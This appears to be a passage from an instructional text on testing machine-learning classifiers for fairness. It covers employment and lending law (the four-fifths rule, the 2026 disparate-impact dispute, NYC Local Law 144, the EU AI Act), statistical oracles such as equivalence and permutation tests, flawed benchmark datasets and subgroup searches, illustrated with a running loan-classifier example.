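The best-known tolerance comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.80 for any race, sex or ethnic group as evidence that a selection procedure puts the group at a disadvantage, which is called adverse impact.

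The Guidelines apply to employment, while lending is covered by a separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If a hiring tool had the same figures as the loan classifier, its ratio of 0.72 would fall below the 0.80 threshold. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to select 160 people from group B instead of 144.

The rule is only a rule of thumb, because a ratio does not show how many people it is based on. An employer that hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.60, and hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. The Guidelines therefore allow agencies to disregard a low ratio that is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.80, such as 0.85, does not protect an employer from liability, because the Guidelines also allow agencies to find adverse impact when a smaller difference is both statistically and practically significant,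 or when the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

The ratio can also hide a large difference in refusal rates. If a tool accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

Nor does a ratio below 0.80 prove that an employer has broken the law. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, provides for disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. A case that goes to trial has three steps:

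1. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A fairness test mostly provides evidence for the first step. It can also matter at the third step if the employer compared several models and rejected one that was just as accurate and had a smaller gap.

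### The dispute over disparate impact

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact claims low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional.

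The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) rests on the view that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment and not equal results. The Office argues that nearly every job qualification affects some protected group more than others, so an employer who fears liability has a reason to make decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Office also objects to the cost of defending a selection procedure. The Guidelines set 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a study showing that an exam predicts job performance.

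This reasoning also applies to fairness testing. Employers often cannot know whether a procedure has an adverse impact until they study its results by group, and the Office complains that the rules therefore bring race into the assessment of almost every employment practice.

The Office would keep disparate impact only to detect probable intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests and similar procedures would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. The person suing would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed.

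Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a reply on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's account, summarizes their case:

- Since 1964, Title VII has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, so it was never only about motive.
- The Supreme Court has applied the rules on intent and on impact together for decades without finding a constitutional conflict.
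- The Office relies heavily on an opinion in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone.
- It gives no evidence that the law generally pushes employers towards decisions based on race.
- Disparate impact is one of the few legal reasons employers have to check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers.

The defenders have the stronger argument about current law. Congress wrote "business necessity" into the statute, and that requirement would have little force if almost any reasonable practice met it. The worry about incentives is harder to dismiss, since New Haven did act on them. But the Supreme Court ruled against the city, so the law already restrains employers who respond to a disparity by discarding results.

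The Office's opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell points out. Individuals can still sue, and state and local agencies can enforce similar laws. The opinion does not cover age discrimination, although the Supreme Court has allowed age claims based on disparate impact since 2005.

In early July 2026 the EEOC announced plans to rescind the Guidelines in two rulemakings, one for the interpretive rules and one for record-keeping. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026), a note from the law firm Seyfarth, reported on 6 July that the agency had not yet issued a proposed or final rule for either, and that the existing rules applied until it finished. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has submitted for White House review a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines. A team that wants to rely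 on the four-fifths rule therefore needs to check that it is still in force.

Losing the record-keeping rules could affect testing more than losing the ratio. Seyfarth notes that these rules, together with federal reporting duties that the EEOC also plans to abolish, have been employers' legal basis for collecting data on applicants' race and sex. Anyone can calculate the ratio without the Guidelines, as long as they know which group each applicant belongs to.

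Some employers now wonder whether to test at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Even on the Office's reading, refusing an equally good alternative with less impact can suggest intentional discrimination, so employers still have a reason to look for one. Responding to a failed test needs more care, because the 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for each group, which Hardt and colleagues use to achieve equal opportunity, are therefore legally dangerous in hiring.

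### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

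In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from only 13. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, so these figures do not show how many employers broke it.

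Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. These audits may not be representative of hiring tools in general, because an employer with a poor result has a strong incentive to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it. The ratios are also averages, so a tool with a good ratio can still discriminate in particular jobs.

The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

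### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates the testing process in more detail but leaves the choice of fairness measure to the provider, the organization that develops a system or has it developed. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A European lender that built the loan classifier for its own use would be the provider.

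Article 9 requires providers of these systems to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose, and then to test the system against them. The loan requirement in the table has this form because it fixes the measure and the tolerance before the test. But the Act contains no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so it doesn't establish whether a gap of ten percentage points is acceptable.

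Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used.

Checking for bias by ethnicity requires data on ethnicity, which European data protection law generally forbids organizations to process. Ramadan and colleagues call this a legal conundrum. The Act as adopted in 2024 partly resolves it by allowing providers of high-risk systems to process such "special categories" of data, which also include health and religion, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete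 it once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can test for bias by either under the ordinary data protection rules.

Article 72 requires providers to go on collecting and analysing data about the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a plan for post-market monitoring.

Most of these duties will not apply to lenders and employers until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply to systems such as credit scoring and recruitment tools from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. It also set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the 2027 and 2028 dates.

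## Test oracles: how a requirement becomes a pass or a fail

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct one, but nobody knows the correct decision for a loan application. Testers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the oracle problem.

Fairness testers often have no known correct decision to check against, which is called the oracle problem, so they compare decisions with each other. They can compare them within pairs of related applications, which gives a verdict on each pair, or between groups, which gives one verdict on the whole sample. Neither comparison shows whether a particular decision was right. For example, a pair of applicants who differ only in group passes even if the classifier wrongly refuses both.

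### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation describes how a program's output should change, if at all, when its input changes in a known way. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still check that a sine program gives the same value for 1 and for π − 1. If the values differ, the program has a bug, although the tester may not know which value is wrong.

For a classifier, the usual relation is flip invariance, which 30 of the loan classifier's 1,000 pairs violate. If the requirement is that a flip must never change a decision, a single violation fails the classifier. If the requirement permits a small share of violations, the tester has to estimate that share for future applicants. The estimate is 3%, plus or minus about one percentage point, so the classifier meets a limit of 5% but not one of 1%. The tester can't tell from these 1,000 applications whether it meets a limit of 3%.

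Comparing the scores in each pair requires a tolerance, because two scores are rarely identical. Chen and colleagues describe a relation from Udeshi and colleagues that requires the two scores to differ by less than a threshold the tester chooses. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more and the tester sets the threshold at 0.05. An applicant whose score drops from 0.62 to 0.59 after a flip passes the score test but loses the loan. An applicant whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.70 fails the score test but still gets the loan. The second drop matters if the lender also uses the score to set the interest rate.

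Text has no single field that records a person's group, so researchers test a text classifier by changing all the words that reveal the group, such as names and pronouns, and expect the same class as before. In 2018, Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote 11 sentence templates, filled them with names and nouns for people of different sexes and races, and compared the emotion and sentiment scores that programs gave to the sentences in each pair. If a program writes text instead of classifying it, two equally fair answers may have different wording, so testers compare properties such as sentiment, politeness or toxicity. They usually measure these with another program, and an error in that program may cause the test to fail.

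Some metamorphic relations don't change the protected attribute. Rajan and colleagues added noise and other distortions to speech recordings and measured how much a speech recognizer's error rate rose for each demographic group. If the increases differed by more than a set threshold, they counted the difference as a fairness bug. This test needs a statistical oracle because its result depends on group error rates.

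### Gaps, ratios and sampling error

A group measure becomes an oracle only when someone sets a tolerance. *Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) reports that AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, treats differences between −0.1 and 0.1 and ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. The loan classifier's approval rates fall outside both ranges, with a gap of 0.14 and a ratio of 0.72. Whether a ratio passes can depend on which group's rate is the divisor. A ratio of 0.81 passes, but its inverse, 1.23, fails. The four-fifths rule avoids this by always dividing by the highest rate.

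Comparing a measured gap directly with a tolerance ignores chance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that this treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. If the requirement covers only one quarter's applications and these 1,000 are all of them, the measured gap is exact and chance doesn't matter. But the 1,000 are only a sample if the team wants to know how the classifier will treat future applicants.

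The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another. For two rates p in groups of size n, it is:

SE = √( pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB )

For the approval rates, the standard error of the gap is √(0.50 × 0.50/600 + 0.36 × 0.64/400), or about 0.032. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap, so here it runs from 8 to 20 percentage points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples.

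A hypothesis test starts by supposing that the true gap is zero, the null hypothesis. Dividing the measured gap by its standard error gives z, about 4.4 for the approval rates. If the true gap were zero, only about one sample in 100,000 would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. That probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

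The result for true positive rates is less clear because they are calculated from only the 600 applicants who would repay. The gap is 8 points, with a standard error of 4.1 points and a 95% interval from about 0 to 16. The p-value is 5.3%, just short of significance, but a common variant that pools the two groups gives 4.9%. With a tolerance of ten points, we can't tell from these data whether there is a bug.

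### The permutation test

Some measures have no convenient formula for the standard error. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, offer a test that works for any measure. For the loan classifier's true positive rates, the steps would be:

1. Calculate the gap between the groups and divide it by its standard error. Without a formula, estimate the standard error by drawing many new samples from each group's applicants, with replacement, and seeing how much the gap varies.
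2. Shuffle the group labels at random, so that 600 people are labelled A and 400 are labelled B. Everyone keeps their own decision and repayment outcome.
3. Recalculate the gap and divide it by the standard error for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often a shuffled result is at least as extreme as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Dividing by the standard error, called studentizing, is essential. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people and a classifier with the same error rates in both, so every alarm was false. Positives made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. At a significance level of 5%, the test gave false alarms in 12.2% of simulations without studentizing and 4.9% with it.

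The difference arises because shuffling evens out the number of positives in each group. In the real data, the second group has only about 40 positives, so its false negative rate varies widely between samples. After a shuffle, each group has about 100 positives and the gap varies about 20% less, so an ordinary gap in the real data looks exceptional. The loan classifier would be less affected, since shuffling changes the numbers of reliable applicants only from 400 and 200 to about 360 and 240.

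FairTest, the tool by Tramèr and colleagues, used a permutation test without this correction. In another simulation, DiCiccio and colleagues made the size of a model's errors depend on the protected attribute but kept the two uncorrelated. FairTest's method wrongly reported a correlation 75% of the time.

### Equivalence testing and sample size

Ferrara and colleagues propose that a classifier violates demographic parity if a statistical test rejects the hypothesis of a zero gap. The team then doesn't have to choose a tolerance, but the verdict depends on the amount of data. A gap of half a percentage point would be highly significant with a million applications, while the loan classifier's 14-point gap would not be significant with only 40. A lender could therefore avoid a failure by testing the classifier on very few applications.

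*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the company instead. It uses equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation for showing that two medicines have equivalent effects. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company has to provide enough evidence to reject it. At a 5% significance level, the classifier passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

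For the loan classifier, the verdicts on future applicants are:

| Measure | Gap in percentage points | 90% interval | Tolerance of 10 | Tolerance of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 14 | 8.8 to 19.2 | Insufficient information | Fail |
| True positive rate | 8 | 1.2 to 14.8 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| False positive rate | 0 | −4.9 to 4.9 | Pass | Pass |
| Precision | 7 | 1.9 to 12.5 | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |

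Even the false positive rates, which are identical in the sample, would not pass with a tolerance of three points. The approval gap is highly statistically significant, but the data don't establish that it exceeds ten points.

The remedy is more data. Power is the probability that a test will reach the right conclusion when there is something to find. If the true approval gap is 14 points, a sample of this size has only about a 35% chance of showing that it exceeds ten. Huang and Hooker give a formula for the sample size needed, which uses a pilot sample of n₀ people with standard error s:

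n ≥ n₀ × s² × (z₁ + z₂)² / (Δ − d)²

Here Δ is the assumed true gap and d is the tolerance. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, z₁ is 1.645 and z₂ is 0.84. The lender would need about 3,800 applications to show that a 14-point gap in approval rates exceeds the tolerance of 10 points. To show that an 8-point gap in true positive rates is within the tolerance, it would need about 15,800 applicants who would repay, because that gap is only 2 points from the tolerance.

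Huang and Hooker applied their method to premium quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. They compared areas where most residents were not white with other areas, after adjusting for local claims costs and for whether the area was in Chicago. To pass, an insurer had to keep the price gap within 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and the price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. All 34 failed, with gaps of $34 to $158 a year. Some failed only because of the dollar limit. The insurer with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in minority areas, well within the ratio limits but nearly twice the dollar limit. The quotes were for one standard driver, and legitimate factors missing from the data may explain part of the gaps.

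The study also found a problem with the standard errors from regression, which auditors often use to adjust for legitimate features. The usual formula treats whatever the regression can't explain as random noise, but a pricing algorithm always gives the same customer the same price. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so the usual ones were too small for some insurers and too large for others. A lender that used regression to compare applicants with similar incomes would have the same problem.

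### Certifying a violation

A regulator that wants to penalize a lender may need strong evidence that the gap is too large, not just a lack of evidence that it is small. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) presents a test for this, in which the auditor first chooses a tolerance and which direction of the gap counts as harmful. The null hypothesis is that the gap lies between zero and the tolerance. The method computes a lower confidence bound for the gap, and if the bound exceeds the tolerance, it serves as a certificate of violation. A positive bound below the tolerance shows that there is a gap, but not that it is too large.

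The calculation uses empirical likelihood, which gives each observed case a weight and finds the most even set of weights that would make the average gap equal a candidate value. If the weights must be very uneven, the candidate is implausible. The test compares the best fit within the tolerance with the best fit for any gap of zero or more. Tang and colleagues set the cut-off for the worst case, in which the true gap exactly equals the tolerance. At a 5% level, large audits would then wrongly certify a violation 5% of the time. For a smaller true gap, this error rate approaches zero as the sample grows.

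The guarantee holds only if the cases are independent and come from a single population, and the group makes up more than a negligible share of that population. The auditor also needs to know a reference rate, such as the other group's approval rate, or be able to estimate it with negligible error.

Certification misses many real violations, so Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive screening methods for early warnings. They simulated audits of 26 groups with a tolerance of 0.25. When every true gap was exactly 0.25, certification wrongly flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive screening method did so in 90%. When every gap was 0.45, certification detected 12% of the violations and screening detected 46%. A screening alert therefore justifies collecting more data but does not prove a violation.

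They then compared COMPAS's precision for Black and white defendants and found, with 90% confidence, that it was at least 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not three. It also supports the developer's claim that high-risk labels were no less accurate for Black defendants.

However, the researchers estimated the reference rate for white defendants from the same dataset, and its sampling error is unlikely to be negligible. Ignoring such error can change a test's result, as the loan classifier shows. With sampling error in both groups included, the 95% lower bound for its approval gap is 8.8 points. If an auditor treated group A's rate of 50% as exact, the bound would rise to just over ten points, and the auditor would conclude that the classifier violates the ten-point tolerance.

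A tolerance can also apply in both directions. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap lies between two limits, which may differ in size, so a requirement could allow a larger gap in favour of one group than in favour of the other.

### Many comparisons

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier has no real gaps, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need a p-value of 0.25% or less. The loan classifier's approval gap would still be significant at that level.

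The correction can also hide real gaps. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a classifier to predict how much American patients would use health care and compared its results across 134 attributes. The true positive rates of the two racial groups differed by 12.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23.8. After a correction for 134 comparisons, the interval ran from −9.3 to 33.4 and the gap was no longer significant. A company could therefore hide a gap by adding irrelevant attributes to the comparison. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before analysing the data and, in the longer run, registering the whole plan in advance.

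A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. Tang and colleagues prove that it works with their certificates if the groups don't overlap and the auditor knows the reference rate. Their proof does not cover an audit that tests women and people over 60 as separate groups, since some people belong to both.

Equivalence testing needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the claim is that every gap is within tolerance, because one wide interval prevents a pass. Teams that repeat a test as new decisions arrive need a sequential method, such as the one in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026).

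### Choosing among the measures

Chen and colleagues count more than 70 fairness measures in AIF360, and these often give conflicting results. Meding and Hagendorff calculated 12 measures of racial bias for their health care classifier. Four indicated bias against white people and eight against Black people, so someone could support either conclusion by reporting only one measure. Statistical corrections don't prevent this, because the measures quantify different things and would conflict even with unlimited data.

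Majumder and colleagues tried to reduce the number of fairness measures a team needs to test. They calculated 26 measures for classifiers trained on seven datasets and grouped the measures whose values rose and fell together, which produced seven clusters. They advise teams to decide what type of fairness they want, find the matching cluster and test one measure from it.

The clusters help remove duplicate measures, such as the gap in false negative rates, which is always the gap in true positive rates with the sign reversed. But measures that are usually correlated can still lead to different verdicts. One cluster contains the gaps in approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, which are 14, 8 and 0 points for the loan classifier. A lender that tested only one of them could choose the false positive rate and report no gap.

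Standard tolerances don't suit every measure either. In the same study, six measures that compare inequality between groups came out as fair in 40 of 42 cases, which may mean only that the toolkit's range is too wide for them. The selection rate came out as unfair on all seven datasets, although it is the overall share of favourable decisions and doesn't compare groups.

It is safer to take the fairness measure from the requirement. If the requirement is equal opportunity, the gap in true positive rates determines whether the classifier passes, and the team can report other measures for information.

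## Testing on sampled data and on subgroups

The simplest source of test inputs is the organization's own records. A lender can run the classifier on last year's applications and compare approval rates by group. Real records also contain patterns that invented ones usually lack. Tramèr and colleagues note that a tester who sent Staples' website made-up customers with high and low incomes would have found no difference in price unless they had also placed the poorer customers farther from rival stores.

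### What can spoil the records

Test results from a sample apply only to people like those in it. In a simulation of a pricing rule like Staples', Tramèr and colleagues found that 6% of lower-income and 6% of higher-income customers across the United States paid the high price. Among white Californians, 8% of lower-income and 4% of higher-income customers paid it. A company that sold only in California would therefore get misleading results from a national sample, and a lender that has moved into a new region since last year can get them by testing on last year's applicants.

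A random sample contains few members of small groups. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 of its members. Testers can instead draw a fixed number from each group and weight the results when they need an overall figure.

The recorded outcomes may themselves be biased. Suppose the lender's staff record a default after one missed payment in group B but only after three in group A. If they therefore record ten of group B's 124 good borrowers as defaulters, measured precision for that group falls from 86% to 79%. The classifier then seems to accept worse risks from group B than it does, and more data recorded the same way would not correct the error.

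Some researchers test the training labels directly. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, ask whether changing a few labels would have changed the decision about a particular person. Trying every possibility is hopeless, since there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 10,000. Their method works as follows:

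1. Rank the training examples by how strongly each label would affect this person's result in a linear regression, and by how many of the network's neurons respond to the example and the person in the same way.
2. Flip the highest-ranked label and retrain the network.
3. If the decision hasn't changed, flip the next label as well, and continue up to a set limit.

The tester can restrict the flips to suspect labels, such as recorded defaults in group B. In more than 1,100 test cases from seven datasets, the method changed only a small share of the labels. If the decision changes, it depended on those labels, but the tester still needs other evidence that they were wrong. The decision for an applicant close to the approval threshold may depend on a few labels even if all of them are correct.

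### Outcomes known only for approved applicants

Because a lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to, the loan classifier's records would look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 280 | 124 |
| Approved and defaulted | 20 | 20 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 300 | 256 |
| Possible true positive rate | 48% to 100% | 33% to 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 70% | 62% |

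The lender can still compare approval rates and precision, but it can't calculate true positive rates because it doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid. Each group's rate is lowest if all of its refused applicants would have repaid and highest if none would. Leaving out the refused applicants would hide any gap between the groups, because every remaining applicant who repaid was approved, which makes both true positive rates 100%.

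The most reliable remedy is to approve some of the refused applicants at random. If the lender did this for one in ten, it would make about 30 extra loans in group A and 26 in group B, and about 36 of the 56 borrowers would default. From the 20 or so who repaid, it could estimate the true positive rate at about 62% to 80% in group A and 51% to 79% in group B. These ranges overlap too much for the lender to detect the actual gap of eight points.

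A cheaper method is to predict the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from the outcomes of approved applicants with similar features. This assumes that the two groups would behave alike, which is doubtful if the original decisions used information that the records don't contain.

### When nobody recorded the protected attribute

Many organizations don't know their applicants' race, sometimes because the law restricts collecting it. They can ask applicants to volunteer the information, but in the hiring records that Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, only 40% of applicants had stated their race.

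Missing group data is harmless only if the people who state their group resemble those who don't. Suppose a lender approves 50% of loan applicants in group A and 36% in group B. Half of the applicants state their group, except that only 30% of refused applicants in group B do. Group B's approval rate then appears to be 48%, and the apparent gap between the groups is two points instead of 14. Asking applicants for their group before the decision prevents the decision from affecting who answers.

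The other solution is to infer the attribute. American lenders and regulators have used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group from the racial make-up of people with the same surname and of the applicant's neighbourhood. Researchers can check these probabilities against mortgage records, because American mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race. In a 2014 study for a trade association of lenders, the consultancy Charles River Associates found that a cut-off of 80% identified fewer than a quarter of African American borrowers. The association opposed the method, but the result also reflects the strict cut-off, since many people's surnames and neighbourhoods don't point clearly to one group.

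The effect of errors in inferred group labels on a fairness test depends on who is mislabelled. Suppose an inference method correctly labels 90% of group A and 75% of group B. If its errors are unrelated to the loan decisions, the measured approval gap shrinks from 14 points to 9.5, and the classifier passes a test that allows a gap of ten points. But members of group B who live in richer, mixed neighbourhoods may be more likely to get a loan and more likely to be labelled A. If the approval rate is 54% among mislabelled members of group B and 40% among mislabelled members of group A, the measured gap grows to 20 points. The tester therefore needs to know both how common the errors are and how they relate to the decisions.

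### The standard benchmarks

Researchers who can't get real decision records usually use public datasets. Three of the most popular have serious faults.

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US population survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues showed that this threshold was at the 76th percentile of income overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Few people in either group have a positive label, so the choice of threshold partly determines how unfair a model appears.

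The German Credit dataset describes 1,000 loans from the 1970s. In 2019, the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that its usual documentation contained many coding errors. Researchers had determined sex from a field that gives single men and some women the same code, so nobody can reliably compare the sexes. Bad loans also make up 30% of the records, a far higher share than in the bank's actual business.

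The COMPAS data record whether a defendant was arrested again, which depends partly on policing. Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had applied its two-year follow-up rule to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error hardly affects false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, but it distorts precision.

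Researchers also use these datasets inconsistently. In *TESTSGD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe German Credit as having 600 records, and their network classifies it with 100% accuracy, which suggests that they measured accuracy on the training data. Their COMPAS task is to predict the risk score that COMPAS itself assigned, so a perfect model would reproduce any bias in that score.

Ding and colleagues replaced Adult with a set of prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey. Users can choose the income threshold and check whether a result from one state or year holds in another. Newer work such as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses these data, but researchers still use the old datasets too. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) audits simulated applicant screening, and its two real datasets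 are Adult and COMPAS, neither of which contains job applications. The survey data don't solve that problem, because they record people's circumstances and not decisions about them.

### A gap that single attributes hide

A classifier can treat men and women equally, and old and young people equally, yet disadvantage older women. Suppose the 1,000 loan applications divide by sex and age as follows:

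| Approved | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or under | 122 of 300 (41%) | 211 of 450 (47%) | 333 of 750 (44.4%) |
| Over 60 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 111 of 250 (44.4%) |
| Total | 222 of 500 (44.4%) | 222 of 500 (44.4%) | 444 of 1,000 (44.4%) |

Tests by sex and by age both find a gap of exactly zero in approval rates, but women over 60 are approved less than half as often as men over 60. The tests miss this because younger women's higher approval rate raises the overall rate for women, and older men's higher rate raises the overall rate for people over 60.

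A classifier can appear fair by race and by gender separately but be unfair to subgroups that combine them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) calls this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not anyone intends it. In its extreme example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. Real systems also show such patterns. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) cites Buolamwini and Gebru's study of commercial programs that classify faces by gender. Overall accuracy was about 90%, but it was as low as 65% for darker-skinned women and nearly 100% for lighter-skinned men.

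Testers have to limit the search to subgroups that they can describe in advance, such as combinations of sex, age band and region. Without that limit, they would find a disparity in any classifier that wrongly refuses applicants, because those applicants are themselves a subgroup with an approval rate of zero. Even with the limit, the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of features. Tramèr and colleagues counted 84,000 subgroups of at least 100 people in a version of Adult with 15 features, using up to five features to define each group. With 40 features, there were more than 200 million.

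### Searching the combinations

FairTest, the tool by Tramèr and colleagues, avoids testing most of these subgroups by building a decision tree. It measures the association between a protected attribute, such as sex, and the outcome, then tries dividing people by each of the other features. It keeps the division that gives the strongest average association within the resulting groups, and repeats the process inside each group until no division strengthens the association or the groups become too small. In the loan example, dividing applicants by age would immediately reveal the gap between older men and older women. The search can miss a pattern that appears only when two other features are combined, because neither division strengthens the association by itself.

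A search for the largest gaps will also find some that arose by chance. FairTest therefore searches one part of the data and checks its findings on another, with a correction for the number of checks. In the Staples simulation, the tree produced 224 subgroups, of which 100 passed the check. FairTest reported only 21, because it includes a subgroup only if its disparity is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it. On Adult, the tree produced 108 subgroups, of which 57 passed and 10 were reported. Some of the subgroups that failed the check may have had real gaps that were too small to confirm.

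Tramèr and colleagues also tested FairTest by planting disparities in data on about a million synthetic users. It made no false discoveries but often missed weak effects in small groups. Each follow-up investigation needs fresh test data, so the developer must decide in advance how many to run. Reserving data for three investigations instead of one reduced the number of subgroups in the Staples report from 21 to 13.

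FairVis leaves more of the judgement to a person. Users can define their own subgroups or have the program suggest some by clustering people with similar features. It describes each cluster by its most uniform features, so a cluster that is 99% male appears as mostly male. Users then sort the clusters by a measure such as false positive rate and compare similar groups to see which feature might explain a difference.

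This helps when nobody knows which groups to check, but sorting the groups brings chance results to the top. If a classifier had the same underlying approval rate of 44% for every group, the lowest observed rate among 100 separate groups of 50 people would typically be about 27%. FairVis lets users hide small groups, which reduces this problem but doesn't measure it.

TestSGD, a tool by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lists combinations of rules such as "male, white, aged 40 to 59" and keeps those that cover at least 5% of the training data. The 50 women over 60 would only just qualify. For each combination, the tool slightly alters real records to generate at least 1,000 inputs inside the group and 1,000 outside it. It continues until the margin of error for the gap between the two groups' prediction rates is at most five percentage points. In one example, a model predicted a high income for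 28.3% of the generated white men aged 40 to 59 and 9.1% of everyone else.

The margin of error is misleadingly low when a small group is enlarged with altered copies. A thousand altered copies of applications from 50 women over 60 would give a margin of about 2.6 points for their approval rate, compared with about 11.5 for the 50 real applications. The copies give a more precise estimate of how the classifier treats people very similar to those 50, but no information about other women over 60. The minimum group size also doesn't apply to the comparison group. TestSGD's largest gap on a bank marketing dataset is between clients under 90 and clients aged 90 or over, who are presumably few.

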